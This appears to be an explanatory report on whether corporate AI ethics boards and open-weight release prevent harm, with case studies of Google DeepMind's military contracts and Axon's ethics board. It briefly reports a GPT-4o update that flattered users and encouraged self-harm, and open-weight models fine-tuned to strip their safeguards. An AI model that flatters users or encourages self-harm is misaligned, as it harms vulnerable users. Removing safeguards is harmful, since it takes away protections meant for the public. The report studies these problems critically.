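# Internal ethics boards and open-source release as safeguards against harm from commercial AI

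## The two safeguards and how each is supposed to prevent harm

In the AI industry, an ethics board is a group of employees or outsiders that a company appoints to review the ethics of its products or contracts. Open release means that a company publishes parts of an AI system, such as the trained model or its code, so that outsiders can inspect and use them. AI companies adopted both ideas early and voluntarily. Google promised an ethics board when it bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and the founders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, promised in 2015 to share their research openly.

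Internal ethics boards and open-source release are both supposed to protect people from AI products that are on sale or about to be, such as a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm or an image generator that turns a classmate's photograph into pornography. Whether they do depends on specific decisions within each company and on which version of the safeguard it adopted, because both terms cover arrangements of very different strength.

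### Kinds of ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines such a board broadly as a "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The simplest kind is a committee of the company's own staff. Microsoft has long had one, the Aether Committee, which advises its leadership. The company also runs launch reviews, the tests and approvals that a product passes before it reaches users. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures don't show how many launches the reviewers stopped.

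An outside advisory council draws its members from universities, medicine or civil society. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announces one whose members study psychology, child development and how people use computers. Some of them had already advised OpenAI on parental controls, helping it choose which controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager may be in distress. The members advise and pose questions, but "we remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. The company may reject the council's advice, which is the defining feature of an advisory body.

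A veto is a formal right to stop a launch or a contract even if management objects, and it is rare. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board whose decisions bound the company, Meta's Oversight Board. It could overrule Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, for example by ordering a post restored, which is a much narrower power than stopping a product.

### Five design questions

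A board's effectiveness depends on seemingly administrative details. Schuett and colleagues sort them into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions (and whether they bind the company), and what resources it gets.

An internal ethics board could advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. Overseeing releases is the most direct way to prevent harm from products, since a company can still fix or drop a product before launch with little effect on anyone outside the company. But a board whose work ends at launch will miss harm that builds up over months of use.

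The legal structure of an ethics board involves a trade-off between access and independence. Staff members know whom to ask and how the company works, but management can disband their committee at will, and members who oppose a popular product risk their careers. A separate legal entity is more independent and can bind the company through a contract, but it sees less because it relies on public information and whatever the company gives it. For its Oversight Board, Meta funded a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members.

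Membership covers appointment, removal, numbers, expertise, time and pay. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions, and that a board is more independent when it chooses its own future members. The time members give may matter as much as either of these protections. None of the outside boards they examined seemed to require full-time work, and a dozen part-time members probably could not examine nearly as many launches as Microsoft reports.

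A board may fail to adopt any decision if the required majority or the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) is too high, and it cannot respond to an emergency if only the company can call an extra meeting. Even when an outside board's decisions are binding, a company that defies them faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. Members of an advisory board can still put pressure on the company by publishing their advice or resigning in public, and employees may threaten to leave.

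The resources a board needs are money, information and sometimes outside experts. Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta paid into a trust several years ahead so that it could not use each year's payment as leverage. Information is harder to secure, because a company can withhold it, delay it or bury the important page in a long document, and the board may never know.

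Schuett and colleagues offer a design guide based on examples and general experience of corporate governance. They did not measure whether one design prevents more harm than another. They see a board as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates the work of others, and they warn that it could backfire if teams rely on it and check their own products less carefully.

Many boards are also suspected of existing for show. This is usually called ethics washing, which means using ethical commitments to improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, distinguishes this from a slower process in which a company sets up real oversight that then loses influence as competition shortens deadlines and moves authority elsewhere. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, which are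 weak evidence of who held influence inside a company. The distinction is still useful because a board that began in earnest and lost influence needs a different remedy from one that only ever existed for publicity.

### Degrees of open release

A trained AI model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that offers a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). If the company lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight.

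People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself need not be public, a concession that remains contested, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes. The steps below combine that paper's scale with the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

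| What the company provides | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An app only | Use the product and observe its answers | Midjourney v7 |
| An API | Build on the model and test it at scale; sometimes fine-tune it on the company's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Weights | Run, examine and alter the model without the company's knowledge | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, code and information about the data | Also study how the developer made the model, and build a close equivalent | Pythia |
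| Weights, code and the full training data | Also reproduce the training | OLMo |

In the table, fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. Licence terms can restrict use at any of these steps. The BigScience research project released its language model BLOOM with the data and code but limited how it could be used, while Meta's Llama licences are restrictive enough that Llama does not usually count as open source.

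A company can also publish its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model before each conversation. This takes little effort and is possible even with a hosted model. Readers learn what the instructions are but not how reliably the model follows them. Without an independent check, they must also trust that the published text is the one in use.

Partial release can encourage a form of ethics washing that critics call "open-washing", in which a company markets a system as open but withholds the parts outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse it.

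### What openness makes possible, and what it rules out

Open release is supposed to prevent harm by letting more people look for faults. A company has a limited number of testers, who work to its deadlines. Once the weights are public, academics, regulators and rival firms can also test the model and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some research, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer internally, requires the weights and not just API access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes these benefits and two others. Users can adapt a model to a neglected language or run it on their own machines, where private data stays private. They also depend less on a handful of firms, so a hospital or a small country does not have to accept whatever one supplier decides. Some of the writers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that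 has released open models, and so have an interest in the case for openness, but the paper gives equal space to the dangers.

The chief danger of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies elsewhere keep working.

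So the effect of an outsider finding a fault depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The company can fix a hosted model for everyone, if it chooses to, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a corrected version and leave each person running the old one to decide whether to switch. Some will not want the correction. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

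Open-source release lets many more people study the model, which makes faults that show up in a laboratory easier to find. But the developer can no longer see how people use it, so harm to actual users becomes harder to trace.

People also disagree about how much of that harm should count against the release. Defenders of openness focus on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is a fair test, since withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when releases are judged one at a time, each addition may look acceptable, yet a long run of them can add up to a large increase in total risk.

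### A launch decision in numbers

An ethics board can affect a launch in three ways. It can tell managers something they did not know, make them give harm more weight, or block the launch.

Suppose a new feature would earn a firm 10 units, and managers believe it would do 10 units of harm to users. The board investigates and shows that the harm is really 30. The firm bears only part of the harm to users, so it counts only a share of it and launches whenever its gain exceeds that share.

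| Share of harm the firm counts | Balance if harm is 10 | Balance if harm is 30 | Decision after the board's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Launch anyway |
| 50% | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Hold back |

The board did equally good work in both firms. A firm goes ahead if the share of the harm it counts is below the break-even share, which is the gain divided by the harm. The board's finding lowers the break-even share from 10/10 to 10/30, so it reverses the decision only in a firm that counts more than a third of the harm. The firm that counts a tenth would go ahead until the harm passed 100. To stop it, the board would have to make it count a larger share, for instance by publishing the finding so that the firm loses customers or faces lawsuits when it harms users.

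Information can still lead the less scrupulous firm to improve its product if the improvement is cheap. If a fix costs 1 and cuts the harm from 30 to 10, the firm that counts a tenth of the harm ends up with 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. This is better than the 7 it gets without the fix, so it adopts it. If the fix costs 4, the firm ends up with 5 and refuses. The firm that counts half of the harm would adopt the fix at either cost. An advisory body in the less scrupulous firm should therefore be expected to win small improvements but lose the arguments that matter most.

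A board's veto prevents the harm by blocking the feature, whatever share of the harm the firm counts. But a firm that counts a tenth of the harm then gives up a net gain of 7, and will be tempted to abolish the board or narrow its remit as soon as doing so costs less than losing the launches it expects the board to block.

Real managers do not put a single number on harm, and colleagues in the same firm weigh it differently. The assumption that firms count only part of the harm is much more realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI developers "only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks. Much depends on the product goal, meaning what a product team has to achieve and how the company measures it, such as by daily users or revenue. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people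 in product roles about generative AI. One manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had tested one by attacking it. Audits and adversarial tests were more common where employers gave clear incentives, but privacy measures, which individuals can take with little effort, had no statistically reliable link to those incentives. The answers are self-reported and many respondents worked outside the technology industry, so the survey gives only modest support to the idea that fixes are cheap for a firm and refusals are expensive.

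The same arithmetic applies to open release. Outside researchers can correct the firm's estimate of the harm, and their publicity can raise the share of it that the firm counts, but they cannot block anything. A firm that hosts its model can redo the calculation whenever new evidence arrives, while a firm that releases the weights has to decide once, using what it knows at the time. If someone later finds that the harm is 30, the firm can no longer withdraw the model.

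### Four questions for each case

To judge whether a safeguard reduced harm at a given company, one has to follow the harm through the company's decisions:

1. Was the harm noticed? It matters who saw it, whether this was before or after launch, and whether the news reached anyone who could act.
2. Did the product change? A delay, a redesign, a restriction and a cancelled contract all count. A new statement of principles does not.
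3. Did the change last? Companies can reverse a decision, dissolve the board that made it, or bring the feature back under another name.
4. What else could explain the outcome? A lawsuit, a regulator, bad press, a staff revolt or plain lack of profit may have done the work for which the safeguard got the credit.

The last question is usually the hardest to answer, and the evidence is lopsided. Outsiders seldom hear about it when a reviewer persuades a team to drop a bad idea, whereas a board that fails may leave resignation letters, leaked memos and court filings. Companies also like to publicise cases where their safeguards worked. The best evidence comes from records made at the time, which show what the reviewers advised, what the managers knew and what the product team had to achieve.

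## Google and DeepMind: an ethics board, published principles and a military contract

DeepMind's founders negotiated safeguards before selling the company to Google, while they could still walk away. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the laboratory in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. When they sold it in January 2014, they wanted an ethics board and a ban on military use. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis describing a ban on using DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Twelve years later, Google agreed to supply Gemini, DeepMind's AI model, for classified work at the US Department of Defense.

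### An ethics board for a technology that did not exist

In 2019, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put the board in control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. On paper, this made the board far more powerful than an advisory body, but nothing in the reported terms gave it a say over the products Google was already selling.

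Neither company published the names of the board's members, although a source told *1843* that all three DeepMind founders were among them. This secrecy left the members little means of applying public pressure. Outsiders could not ask them what they had approved, and a resignation in protest would have meant little because the public did not know who the members were.

The board seems to have met once. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a 2015 meeting of a DeepMind safety council at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis and Google's co-founder Larry Page attended. According to Isaacson, the council never met again, and Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk thought it worthless. Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google later that year, so this is a competitor's opinion, but there is no public record of the board deciding anything.

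Hassabis himself lost faith in such boards. He explained why to his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* came out in 2026. Hassabis had first wanted safety to be "trustless", not dependent on anyone's good will. He later worked on building trust with Google's leaders and keeping a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose. According to the longer version of Turner's account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis doubted that a governance board would make the right decision in a crisis.

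### The attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a legal structure of their own before settling for trust. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that the founders tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference, and that Hassabis worked for several years to spin it off or at least let it operate independently. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had sought a structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

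DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to the Journal, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's research instead. The founders had little to bargain with by then. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 showed a loss of £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

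Then DeepMind's work became central to Google's business. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and assigned the new unit, Google DeepMind, to build Gemini. A ban on military use, which in 2014 had covered a research group with hardly any products, would now have covered the model that Google sells to businesses and governments.

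### Two outside panels

Google and DeepMind also tried two boards of outsiders. The more serious one reviewed DeepMind Health, a division that built Streams, an app that warns hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggest acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app. In 2016 DeepMind appointed nine unpaid reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert. The reviewers could commission their own experts and published annual reports.

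*New Scientist*, not the reviewers, revealed the extent of the data sharing in 2016, and in July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law. In its first report, published that same week, Huppert's panel criticised the original agreement and DeepMind's failure to involve the public sooner. The panel broadly supported the project, but in its second report, in June 2018, it worried about how long DeepMind's promises would last. It asked how far DeepMind Health could resist an order from Alphabet to break them, or how much a new chief executive could undo, and urged the company to make its separation from Alphabet harder to reverse.

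Five months later DeepMind announced that Streams would move to a new health division at Google, and the panel closed. DeepMind said hospitals would keep control of their patients' data, so the move did not in itself break that promise. But the move ended the outside scrutiny, and the panel had no power to object.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult uses of AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or reviewed any products. Its collapse therefore shows only that a company can abandon an advisory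 body within days if the trouble of appointing it outweighs the benefit.

### The 2018 principles

A staff revolt led Google to publish its AI principles. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

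That June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven aims for AI and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. Google ruled out weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so, and surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

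In the same year, DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Google's AI chief Jeff Dean signed a separate public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may have been only part of the reason. Google's cloud division also turned away some customers on ethical grounds in these years.

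The weak point in Google's principles was the phrase "principal purpose". A missile guidance system has an obvious principal purpose, but a general cloud service or language model does not. In 2021 Google won a share of Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, without having to change the principles. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract gives Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers access to advanced AI tools.

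### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced new principles without the list of excluded applications. They justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI, including for national security. The new principles call for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights, and commit Google to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

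Hassabis later insisted in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner calls the two statements contradictory, which is fair if a principle is a rule about particular acts. More charitably, Hassabis may have meant the underlying aim of doing more good than harm. But a company that is optimistic enough about the benefits can approve nearly anything by that standard. The old list was useful because it settled some cases before a contract was at stake.

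The table compares the two versions with what journalists have reported of the 2026 contract.

| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | 2026 Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific exclusion | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No specific exclusion | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
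| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The US government, within the law |

### A drone contest that Google left

Google's internal review still had some influence after the revision. In early 2026 the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

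Google's withdrawal from work on American drone swarms is the best evidence in this history that a safeguard at the company stopped a harmful product before it existed. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google officially blamed a lack of resources. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson also said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective. Google may have withdrawn for ethical reasons, for the reasons it gave, or for both. Companies that withdraw on ethical grounds have a reason to give a blander explanation, because they may want the same customer's business later.

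### The contract for classified work

Google signed the larger deal on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended a contract Google already had. In July 2025 the Pentagon had hired Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to build prototype AI tools, for up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the prototypes were meant for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

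The public has not seen the April amendment, but Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises its terms as reported by The Information, a technology news site. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Both sides agree that, without suitable human supervision, the system is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance and "should not be used" for either. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

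Legal experts doubt that the passage about surveillance and weapons obliges the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He warned that this comparison might not hold for the full texts, because OpenAI had published less of its contract. Bullock also thought Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. "Lawful" is a loose limit, because US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which may amount to mass surveillance without breaking any statute.

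In September, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amended agreement contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. None of the Google papers has such a section, but Google's agreement for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may contain one. The Pentagon has been no more forthcoming with Congress. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) complained to the Secretary of Defense that the Pentagon gave "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" when it announced classified-network agreements with eight companies on 1 May.

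Google emphasises that it supplies Gemini through an API, which formally makes Gemini a hosted model. On a classified network, though, Google may be unable to watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Google's cloud division announced in 2025 that customers could run Gemini on systems cleared for secret and top secret work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner guesses that the Pentagon's copy runs on servers with no connection back to Google. If that is right, Google has given up much of the control that a developer normally has over a hosted model, though it has not released the weights to anyone else.

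Nobody has publicly traced a particular death or act of surveillance to Gemini under this contract, and the secrecy makes that very hard to do. Even Anthropic, which tried to keep stricter limits on the military's use of its model Claude, could not track how the model was used in the field. Biddle reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the military had used the company's tools in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

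### The protests and Turner's proposal

More than 600 Google employees had written to Pichai asking the company to refuse all classified AI work, as Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports. Google signed the contract within hours of the letter becoming public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter later had about a thousand signatures, but the contract remained in place.

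Several things had changed since Project Maven. One engineer who resigned in 2018 told Nolan that Google had learned from that revolt and closed many of the mailing lists staff had used to organise. Layoffs had made jobs less secure. Google was also no longer an exception, as OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could see that they might face similar treatment if they refused.

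Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had been trying to stop the deal since February. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, to intervene. Turner reasoned that Google could easily replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not Dean. Dean and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had made some officials more nervous about relying on Google, which had already dropped one military contract under staff pressure.

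Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon. It would forbid untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose a seven-member body to review contracts. Two seats would go to Google's cloud division, members would recuse themselves only from their own deals, and no review could delay a contract by more than ten days.

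The board would have had no veto. It would have advised the chief scientist and Pichai privately, but an annual report to all of Google's AI employees would have disclosed each time management overruled it. Management could have dissolved the board only after giving notice and disclosing any rule breaches that the board had found and Google had not yet fixed. Turner was trying to make management count more of the harm in the launch arithmetic above, and to deter it from abolishing the board.

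Over lunch on 17 March, Turner invited Dean to lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the offer. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed it to junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal less than four weeks later. Turner learned of it late that night from a group chat and left the company on 9 June.

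This is one participant's account, and parts of it are inference. Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign, because such a threat would have won at least one binding term. Perhaps it would have, but Dean may also have pressed hard in private and lost. Turner reports that specialists in military law praised the proposal, but their praise does not show that the Pentagon would have accepted it. Turner expected the Pentagon to refuse, and hoped Google would then walk away and encourage other companies to do the same.

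René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of the Android platform, also resigned over the deal. He called the decision "unavoidable", Collins reported in June in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). In October Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its AI. Liguori said that employment terms forbade criticism of Google for life, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Such a clause weakens resignation, one of the few sanctions an employee has, because leaving puts much less pressure on a company if the employee cannot explain why.

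Dean left in August to start a new company, in which Google is investing. No public statement connects the departure with the contract.

### Google's defence

Google maintains that it has not abandoned its ethics. The day after the signing, Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote to employees that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days". Walker called it important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. A spokesperson told Reuters that Google still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson called providing commercial models on standard industry terms a responsible approach.

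The Pentagon also denies any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. In October Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns.

There is a reasonable argument against giving Google a veto. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Google's management to decide how an army operates. A supplier that could switch off a system mid-operation would also endanger the soldiers relying on it. But this argument only covers control during operations, and does not explain why Google could not have secured a binding exclusion in advance, or an independent check on whether the Pentagon respected it. Google could also have declined the work, as it had declined the drone contest.

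### Did the safeguards fail, or did management change its mind?

The 2025 revision looks like an open change of mind. Google published the new principles and its reasons for them under Hassabis's name more than a year before it signed the contract. Many people outside the company share the view that democracies need the best military AI. Google had also never promised to avoid armed forces altogether, and its 2018 principles expressly allowed some military work. An ethics board that shared management's new view would have approved the revision, and nobody would say that the board had failed.

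But a change of mind explains the 2026 contract less well. If management had decided that weapons work was acceptable, it would have had no ethical reason to leave the drone contest in February. If the ethics review did prompt that decision, Google was still willing to refuse a weapon when it could recognise one. The April contract named no use, so reviewers had no specific weapon to object to. Turner likewise argues that Google cannot weigh the benefits of its AI against the harms if it does not know what the Pentagon will do with it. The contract is therefore hard to reconcile even with the weaker principles of 2025, which still call for human oversight that Google, as far as outsiders can tell, has no means of checking.

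Management was not open about this step either. Senior managers had assured Turner in March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Google never announced the contract to its staff, and an employee told Nolan that an internal memo on military partnerships did not mention it. Perhaps those managers believed their assurances and were overruled, or perhaps the threat of being treated like Anthropic changed the decision. The money alone is a poor explanation, because the whole 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's $350 billion revenue in 2024, although future government business could be worth far more.

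The 2014 ban on military use shows that putting a commitment in a contract is not enough to protect it. According to Hassabis, the ban was in a contract, but the founders who had asked for it became Google executives, and one of them co-wrote the principles that dropped the weapons pledge. Such a promise needs someone outside the company who can enforce it and will still want to years later.

If management honestly changed its mind, permanent commitments look less attractive, because they can also lock in a mistake. People outside management then need warning of changes. Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023, when the weapons pledge still stood, and worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Employees and customers who rely on a pledge should treat it as a statement of current policy, and a company that wants to be trusted could promise a notice period and a plain list of what the new version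 permits. Turner's rule about dissolving the review body would have provided warning, since it let management change course, but not quietly.

Hassabis's alternative was to rely on trusted people being involved in decisions, which works only as long as they keep that role. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai.

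## Axon: an ethics board for police technology

Axon, an American company that changed its name from Taser in 2017, sells Taser electroshock weapons, police body cameras and an online system for storing evidence. More than 95 per cent of state and local law enforcement agencies in the US use its technology, according to company figures quoted in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon's ethics board lasted four years, whereas Google dissolved its outside council before it met. The board reviewed specific products and published much of its advice, so outsiders can compare its recommendations with the company's actions.

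### The board and its terms

Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, set up the AI ethics board in April 2018, when the company was considering facial recognition for its cameras. Cameras were getting cheaper, and Axon was turning to software subscriptions for income. NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) noted that real-time facial recognition could help Axon sell those subscriptions.

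The board began with eight members and had eleven by mid-2019, including computer scientists, lawyers, privacy specialists and people with police backgrounds. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out its terms. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also paid the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, $20,000 towards staffing the board and preparing the report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member and later chaired the board.

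The board's purpose was to advise Axon, "not to formally approve particular products", and it had no veto. But Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Members signed limited confidentiality agreements, which let them speak about a product once Axon had made it public but required them to keep the details secret if Axon dropped it. The public record may therefore leave out some of the board's successes.

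Civil rights groups distrusted the arrangement from the start. On the day of the first meeting, more than 40 organisations published a letter calling real-time facial recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical". They also argued that the process would be illegitimate unless it centred on people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join, but most declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements.

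The members soon found they could not examine everything Axon sold. They received only short briefings on a new Taser, body camera and in-car system. They decided to concentrate on AI products still in development, where changes were cheaper.

### The advice against facial recognition

Facial recognition took up more of the board's time than any other subject. The members distinguished between face matching, which identifies someone by comparing their face with a database, and software that finds faces in a video so that police can blur them. They supported the blurring software because it makes footage cheaper to release to the public. In June 2019 they advised Axon not to develop face matching, either on body cameras or in its evidence system.

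Their first reason was accuracy. An advertised accuracy of 99 per cent means little without the conditions of the test. A body camera moves, and it often films people from a distance, at an angle or in poor light. The board understood that face matching performed "quite poorly" in such conditions. It preferred to discuss false positives, which match someone to the wrong person, separately from false negatives, which miss someone who is in the database. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Some false positives may be tolerable in a search for a missing person, but they are more dangerous with a list of wanted criminals, because an officer expecting violence may approach an innocent person.

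The second reason was bias. Existing systems made more errors of both kinds with people of colour, women and young people, partly because engineers had trained them on unrepresentative sets of faces. American policing already treated racial groups unequally, and the board would not accept a tool that made this worse. It wrote, "Until we have something approaching parity, this technology should remain on the shelf."

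Besides better software, the board wanted evidence of a real benefit, limits on what police could do with the product, and an open, democratic decision in each place that adopted it. It did not decide whether face matching on body cameras could ever be justified.

Axon accepted the advice, but in narrower terms than the board had proposed. The board had asked for a commitment not to proceed with development, whereas Smith promised that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Complex's *Taser company Axon isn't down with cops using facial recognition tech*. Axon continued its research, which this promise allowed.

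### Social media and licence plates

The board also persuaded Axon to withdraw a product, a tool for collecting data from social media websites. The board reviewed the tool in 2020 and opposed it. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists the withdrawal among the board's achievements. This may be the board's clearest success if Axon never revived the tool under another name, though little is public about what the tool did or how much Axon expected to earn from it.

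Automated licence plate readers are cameras that record passing number plates and compare them with police lists. Many American police forces already had them when Axon announced that it would make its own. The board did not try to stop Axon, but its second report, in October 2019, made 15 recommendations for limiting the harm, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. The report also called for regulation of the whole industry, and the board's members later said their influence on Axon had helped to promote legislation.

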